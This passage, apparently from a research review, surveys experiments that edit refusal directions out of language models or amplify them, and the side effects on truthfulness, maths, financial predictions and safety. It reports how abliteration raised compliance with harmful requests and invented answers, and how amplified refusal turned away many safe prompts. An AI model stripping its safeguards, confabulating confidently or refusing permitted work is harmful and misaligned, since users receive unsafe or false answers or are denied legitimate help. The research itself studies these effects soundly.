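A practical application produced a similar loss. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to get models to translate and summarise Swiss rulings on violent and sexual crimes without refusing. The team edited Llama 3.3 70B with a procedure that minimises both refusals and drift from the original model. On their court documents, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, and translation quality hardly changed. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and following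 instructions stayed within one point of the original model's. But its TruthfulQA score fell from 71.5% to 64.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a separate safety test rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

The edit may also have made some summaries more faithful. The original model sometimes softened them by leaving out crucial details of an offence. A judge model flagged this in 12.3% of summaries before the edit and 3.7% after. These figures are rough, because judge models agreed only moderately about what counts as softening and any summary has to leave things out. Still, removing refusal may not affect every kind of honesty in the same way.

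### Knowing the answer and giving another

A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that the edit erased knowledge or that it changed what the model says. To separate these explanations, a further experiment on Qwen3.5 27B used a probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones.

The experimenters paired the best true answer to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions with the best false one and compared the probabilities the model gave them. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was unsuitable because test-takers can exploit patterns among the options without knowing the answer. After refusal was carefully removed, with a drift of just 0.034, the share of questions on which the model gave the true answer the higher probability fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. The probe's accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% to 86.7%.

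The edited model therefore still represented the difference between true and false statements, but it favoured false ones more often. The fluency, length and word frequency of the answers didn't explain the shift. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* is consistent with this, since pushing a model away from abstention produced mostly invented answers but left its correct answers intact. But a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so a steady probe score doesn't prove that the model can still retrieve every fact as easily as before.

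The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. After the edit, 30.6% of Qwen's answers contained at least one false claim, up from 18.6%. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the composer is unknown, while the edited model confidently named someone. We would expect this if refusal and abstention were coupled.

Another possible explanation is that the edited model simply makes more claims per answer, which gives it more chances to be wrong. Much of the increase came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with four claims contains a falsehood 19% of the time and one with seven claims 30% of the time, so extra claims alone could produce a rise of about this size. Measuring false claims as a share of all claims would show whether the model had also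 become more willing to assert falsehoods.

Removing refusal affected other models differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers with a falsehood rose from 42.2% to 47.7%. In Gemma 2 9B it stayed about the same, going from 31.5% to 30.8%, as the experimenters had predicted from the model's steady score on the paired answers. Yi-1.5 9B also showed no clear drop on the paired answers. So removing refusal doesn't always make a model less truthful, and size can't explain the difference between models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The overlap between each model's refusal and truthfulness directions might explain it, but researchers would need to measure that overlap in all four models to find out.

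### Skill in mathematics

The maths results fit the impurity account better, because the losses depend heavily on how the edit is done. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several ways of removing refusal. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for permanently editing a refusal direction out of a model.) On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the change ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the method and the model. Each score had a standard error of more than one point, so chance could explain the gain but not the largest loss.

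In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), stronger refusal removal lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to 21.8%, but GSM8K math scores showed no significant loss at any strength. If refusal and arithmetic depended on the same machinery, every successful removal should have damaged arithmetic. These results suggest that a careful edit can usually preserve mathematical skill, while truthfulness is harder to protect.

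### Decisions with nothing to refuse

TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Fafuła chose a task with nothing to refuse in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026). A model played the research director of an investment fund and used analysts' notes and a debate transcript to predict whether a stock would rise or fall.

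Fafuła tested Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an edited version of each on predictions for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks. Each of the four models made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the editing.

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
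| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 before, 2.73 after | 3.46 before, 1.29 after |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words of self-criticism | 0.79 before, 2.18 after | 1.29 before, 2.28 after |
| Change in average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

A rising market can't explain the extra optimism, since both versions of each model received the same notes. The edited versions were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen. General damage from the edit is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Qwen, which followed the instructions about format and content equally well before and after the edit.

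The optimism result is the most reliable because Fafuła registered the prediction in advance. The result on uncertainty words is more tentative because Fafuła settled on the word list only after collecting the data. Another registered prediction, that the edited models would make fewer decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or lower, failed. None of the four models made more than a handful of such decisions.

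If the edit had only removed an uncertainty signal, the models should have expressed less doubt and stated more confidence. Qwen did both. Gemma used fewer words of uncertainty but stated slightly less confidence, and the share of its decisions with confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%. Yet Gemma was no more likely to change its prediction when asked again. Wording of doubt, stated confidence and consistency of decisions can therefore change separately, so an uncertainty direction that affects one may not affect the others.

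Fafuła argues that removing refusal didn't merely reveal views that refusal had suppressed, since the models weren't refusing in the first place. This doesn't completely follow, because a model can have some activity along its refusal direction without refusing, and that activity might make it more cautious about stocks. In that case, the extra optimism would come from losing that caution.

The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute between the two accounts. Both edited models came from the same third party, whose exact method isn't public, so the edited directions may have been impure. Fafuła didn't test an edit of the same size along an unrelated direction, which would show whether any edit makes these models more optimistic. The results cover only one task, in Polish, with one assigned role.

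### Fewer false answers, weaker refusal

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the reverse, whether making a model more truthful weakens refusal. Besides steering Llama 3 8B away from false answers, they tried two published methods for increasing truthfulness. Both methods improved accuracy on TruthfulQA but also led to more unsafe answers. The researchers attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals. They argue that ordinary training can weaken refusal in the same way, by reducing the influence of those heads.

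Their proposed fix protects refusal while a model learns something else. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the shared heads and pick out features related to refusal but not to false answers. Training normally changes a model by many small updates. Before applying each update *g*, they remove the part that lies in the space spanned by the refusal features:

*g*′ = *g* − (part of *g* within the refusal space)

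This resembles ablation, but it removes part of a training update instead of part of an activation, so it keeps refusal in place.

They tested the fix by training Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions. On one set of harmful prompts, a standard lightweight training method raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the fix, the share was 0.6%. Average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks was 75.1% with the fix and 76.4% without it. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, 55.2% of answers were unsafe without the fix, compared with 4.0% with it.

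The researchers gave the fix an advantage over standard training by adding 200 harmful prompts. Those prompts can't fully explain its better results, since another method that also received them produced 14.0% unsafe answers after training on harmless data. A bigger limitation is that the main results measure commonsense accuracy, not whether the model makes things up. They show that a model can learn a harmless task and keep its refusals, but not that it can do so while becoming more truthful, which was the original problem.

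Training on unrelated data can also weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained seven chat models on harmless general instructions, three times each. Refusal weakened in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Training on narrower tasks, such as maths problems, mostly had little effect. So if a model refuses less after truthfulness training, that is weak evidence that refusal is specifically linked to truthfulness, unless similar training on other subjects leaves refusal intact.

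A different kind of steering had the opposite result. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) trained three models on data that encourages hallucination (made-up answers) and used steering during the training to prevent it. The steering strengthened refusal, and it affected refusal more than hallucination. But the training data had weakened refusal, so the steering may mainly have undone that damage.

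Together with Mahmoud and colleagues' work, this means that training a model to make things up and steering it away from false answers can both weaken refusal, so truthfulness and refusal can't simply be opposite ends of one scale.

### Amplifying refusal

Making a model refuse more can also damage its other abilities. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that was active when the small model Phi-3 Mini refused a request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail. They then held that feature at a high value while the model answered other prompts:

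| Measure | Unmodified | Moderate amplification | Strong amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School maths | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |

The researchers found no refusals among the model's answers to the benchmark questions, so it was getting those questions wrong. On the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it had started choosing option C far more often than any other. Amplifying refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its general knowledge score, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

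O'Brien and colleagues concluded that these losses probably come from feature steering in general, not from refusal in particular. When they also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, the losses were similar or larger, and the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This result weakens the evidence that refusal is closely tied to general skill.

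TruthfulQA scores fall both when researchers remove refusal and when they amplify it, so the drop after removal may partly come from disturbing the model in any way. But scores on other benchmarks stay steady after careful removals, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

### What to measure before calling an edit clean

Developers who want fewer needless refusals should also test harmful requests, common misconceptions and questions about things that don't exist. For the last group, they should count correct abstentions and invented answers separately. If they measured only the refusal rate, a change from "I don't know who wrote that" to an invented author would count as progress. For harmful requests, they should score the content of replies as well as count refusals.

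Training a model to abstain carries the opposite risk, that it will also change safety refusals without anyone noticing. Developers should test the model on harmful requests before and after training, and compare the result with a model trained on unrelated data in the same format. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) supports testing refusal separately from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It reports reducing the sycophancy a model learned in training by up to 62%, but warns that this doesn't establish better behaviour on harmful requests.

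To measure only the effect of an edit, auditors should give the original and edited models identical tokens and run both at the same numerical precision. Fafuła found that the edited Gemma came with an older chat template that garbled the instructions, and had to repeat the whole run with the original template. In an earlier pilot, the two versions had used different kinds of numerical compression, and some results changed when Fafuła switched to uncompressed models.

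An audit should include open-ended answers and decisions that involve no refusal, as well as multiple-choice tests. If auditors use drift, they should measure it on the questions where they fear a change as well as on ordinary text. They also need enough questions to detect a change. Llama 3.1 8B's false answers rose by 5.5 percentage points, or about 43 of 790 questions. On a 100-question test, the same rise would be only five or six questions, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Finding "no significant change" on a small test therefore doesn't show that an edit had no side effects. It is better to decide in advance how large a change would be acceptable, then use enough questions to rule out anything larger.

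To find out whether impurity or coupling causes the damage, researchers could edit copies of one model along its raw refusal direction, a cleaned direction and an unrelated direction, using the same procedure for each. The raw and cleaned edits should remove the same share of refusals, so that neither does less damage simply because it is weaker. A fourth edit could protect truthfulness and uncertainty as Cristofano protected logic and coding. If that model answered harmful requests but still expressed uncertainty about questions it couldn't answer, impurity would be the better explanation. If it lost those expressions of uncertainty along with its refusals, while the unrelated edit left them intact, that would be strong evidence of coupling.
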